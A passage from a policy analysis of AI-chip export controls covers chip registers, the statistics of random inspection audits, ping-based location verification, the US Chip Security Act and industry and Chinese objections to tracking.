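Grunewald and Fist later suggested a leaner version, in which anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips in a deal involving a foreign place or company would have to tell BIS within a month. They believed BIS could introduce this without a larger budget or new powers. However, a smuggler could avoid being reported by buying 100 chips or fewer at a time.

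A smuggler could also file a false report, but the register would then contain a specific claim that an inspector could check, such as that chips with certain serial numbers are in a certain building in Johor. Failing to report would itself be an offence.

### An audit of 500 chips

CNAS designed its inspections to answer a yes-or-no question: have smugglers taken at least 10,000 chips out of a million? If they have, each chip drawn at random has a 99% chance of not being one of them. After enough draws, inspectors would almost certainly have come across at least one. The number of inspections needed is

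ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − smuggled chips ÷ all chips)

Reaching 90% confidence would take 229 inspections, or about 460 a year if BIS repeats the test every six months. That is nearly half the number of end-use checks BIS carried out in 2021. A permanent mail-in programme would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff in 30 offices around the world.

Nobody now seriously doubts that chips are smuggled on a large scale, so it is more useful to ask how many. Suppose BIS checks a random sample of 500 chips from a register of a million and finds 10 missing. That suggests 2% of the register, or 20,000 chips, is missing, with a 95% range of roughly 10,000 to 36,000. If it checked 2,000 chips and found 40 missing, the range would narrow to about 14,000 to 27,000. The register's size hardly affects the precision of the percentage, so a sample of 500 would estimate it almost as precisely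 for a register of ten million.

The true rate could be much higher than 2%. Roughly 3.6 million H100e were outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. If smugglers had diverted Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e from sales to countries other than these two, about 15% of everything sold to those other countries would be missing. An audit of 500 chips would then give a range of about 12% to 18%. The upper end of that range is one and a half times the lower end, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's interval.

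### Clusters, refusals and staged audits

A real audit would be less precise than this, because chips sit together in data centres. Inspectors would save on travel by visiting 50 sites and checking ten chips at each. But a smuggler who ships out one server will probably ship out the others too, so the second chip at a site adds less information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample = chips checked ÷ (1 + (chips per site − 1) × similarity)

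Similarity is 0 if chips at the same site are no more alike than chips at different sites, and 1 if the chips at each site are always all present or all missing. At 0.5, the 500 chips provide only as much information as 91 independent ones. At 1, they provide as much as 50, one for each site. If all ten missing chips came from a single site, the estimate would still be 20,000, but the 95% range would run from about 500 to more than 100,000. Checking fewer chips at more sites would make the estimate more precise, but would cost more.

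Refusals could make the estimate even less reliable. Suppose the owners of 50 of the 500 chips turn the inspectors away, and ten of the other 450 chips are missing. The share of missing chips is 2% if all 50 are in place and 12%, or 120,000 chips, if all 50 are gone. BIS could treat a refusal as a reason to investigate, or even to stop further sales to the owner, but it could not count the chips as smuggled.

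Owners can also deceive inspectors. Grunewald and Fist describe a Chinese company that ordered about 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian broker, who rented space in a local data centre to hold them in case Nvidia's staff came to check. An inspector who visited in the weeks before the chips went to China would have found them in place. Prosecutors allege that audits were staged in the Supermicro case too. If inspectors failed to detect half of all missing chips, finding ten in the sample would mean a true rate of 4% instead of 2%.

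Repeated visits at short notice would make it harder to stage an inspection, especially if inspectors checked each chip's cryptographic identity and not just the label on the box. Some missing chips will have innocent explanations, such as a scrapped server or a clerical error, so inspectors would have to follow up each case before calling a chip smuggled.

### Using pings to narrow the search

Avellar suggests using ping checks as a first line of detection and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong. Inspecting a random sample of the unconfirmed chips could also produce a better estimate of how many are missing. Suppose ping checks confirm that 950,000 of the million registered chips are outside China but cannot confirm this for the other 50,000. Inspectors pick 200 of the 50,000 at random and find that 80, or 40%, are missing. The estimate for all 50,000 would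 then be 20,000 missing chips, with a 95% range of about 17,000 to 24,000.

Inspectors check fewer than half as many chips as in the 500 random inspections, but the range is much narrower because they no longer spend most of their time on chips that are where they should be. But if someone has faked replies, those chips will be among the 950,000 that were cleared, and no inspector will check them. Inspecting a few hundred of the cleared chips as well would show whether this was happening on a large scale.

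### What a correct location leaves out

Tracking would reveal little about the chips that smugglers have already taken to China, because few of the buyers will install an update that reveals the chips' location. This gap will matter less over time. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 15% of it in two years.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that tracking does not show who rents a chip. The Nvidia chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba in Southeast Asia would have passed a location check as long as they stayed there. Even a chip in the United States may belong to a Chinese company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

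A ping doesn't reveal who is renting a chip or what the chip is computing. A chip used to train a frontier model would send the same reply as one that recommends videos. Investigators need the cloud company's customer records to identify the renter, and the developer's own logs to find out what the chip computed.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). Some accounts treat this vote as passage by Congress. In May, the full Senate passed a different bill on chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American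 Semiconductors into China* (2026)).

Supporters hope to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

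The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. It would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The original May 2025 bill gave companies six months to comply. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

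How much the act would reveal depends on the mechanism the department chooses. A draft from July 2025 allowed on-site audits, ping checks or periodic certifications by an American company that its chips were all accounted for (House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)). If the department accepted certifications, it would mostly collect companies' own statements. Rehman, a writer with no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. Unless the department added random selection, the audits could catch some smugglers but not measure the smuggling rate.

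### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The demonstrations on H100s support Foster's account, but running the system on millions of chips owned by uncooperative companies would be much harder.

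The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a required tracking feature would give hackers something new to attack. Grunewald and Fist reply that a ping check tells the chip designer only roughly where a chip is and gives the designer no access to other data. The risk therefore depends mainly on how well the designer writes the added software. It is real, but far smaller than the risk from a feature that could control the chip.

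Chinese officials fear that kind of feature. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors and opposes adding any. *The Chip Security Act*, written by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the wording it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch, which does not stop a company from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

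Some supporters of tracking have also discussed locking chips remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, suggests that regulators might one day do this to chips that turn up in restricted places. The paper treats remote locking as a separate mechanism that does not yet exist, but a foreign buyer has reason to ask whether tracking will lead to it.

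The technology industry group ITI makes a commercial version of the argument in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It accepts that companies may have good reasons to verify chip locations themselves, but says a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government and push customers towards other suppliers. For now those customers have few alternatives, since Huawei produces so much less compute than Nvidia. The objection will be stronger if Chinese chipmakers overcome their shortage of memory.
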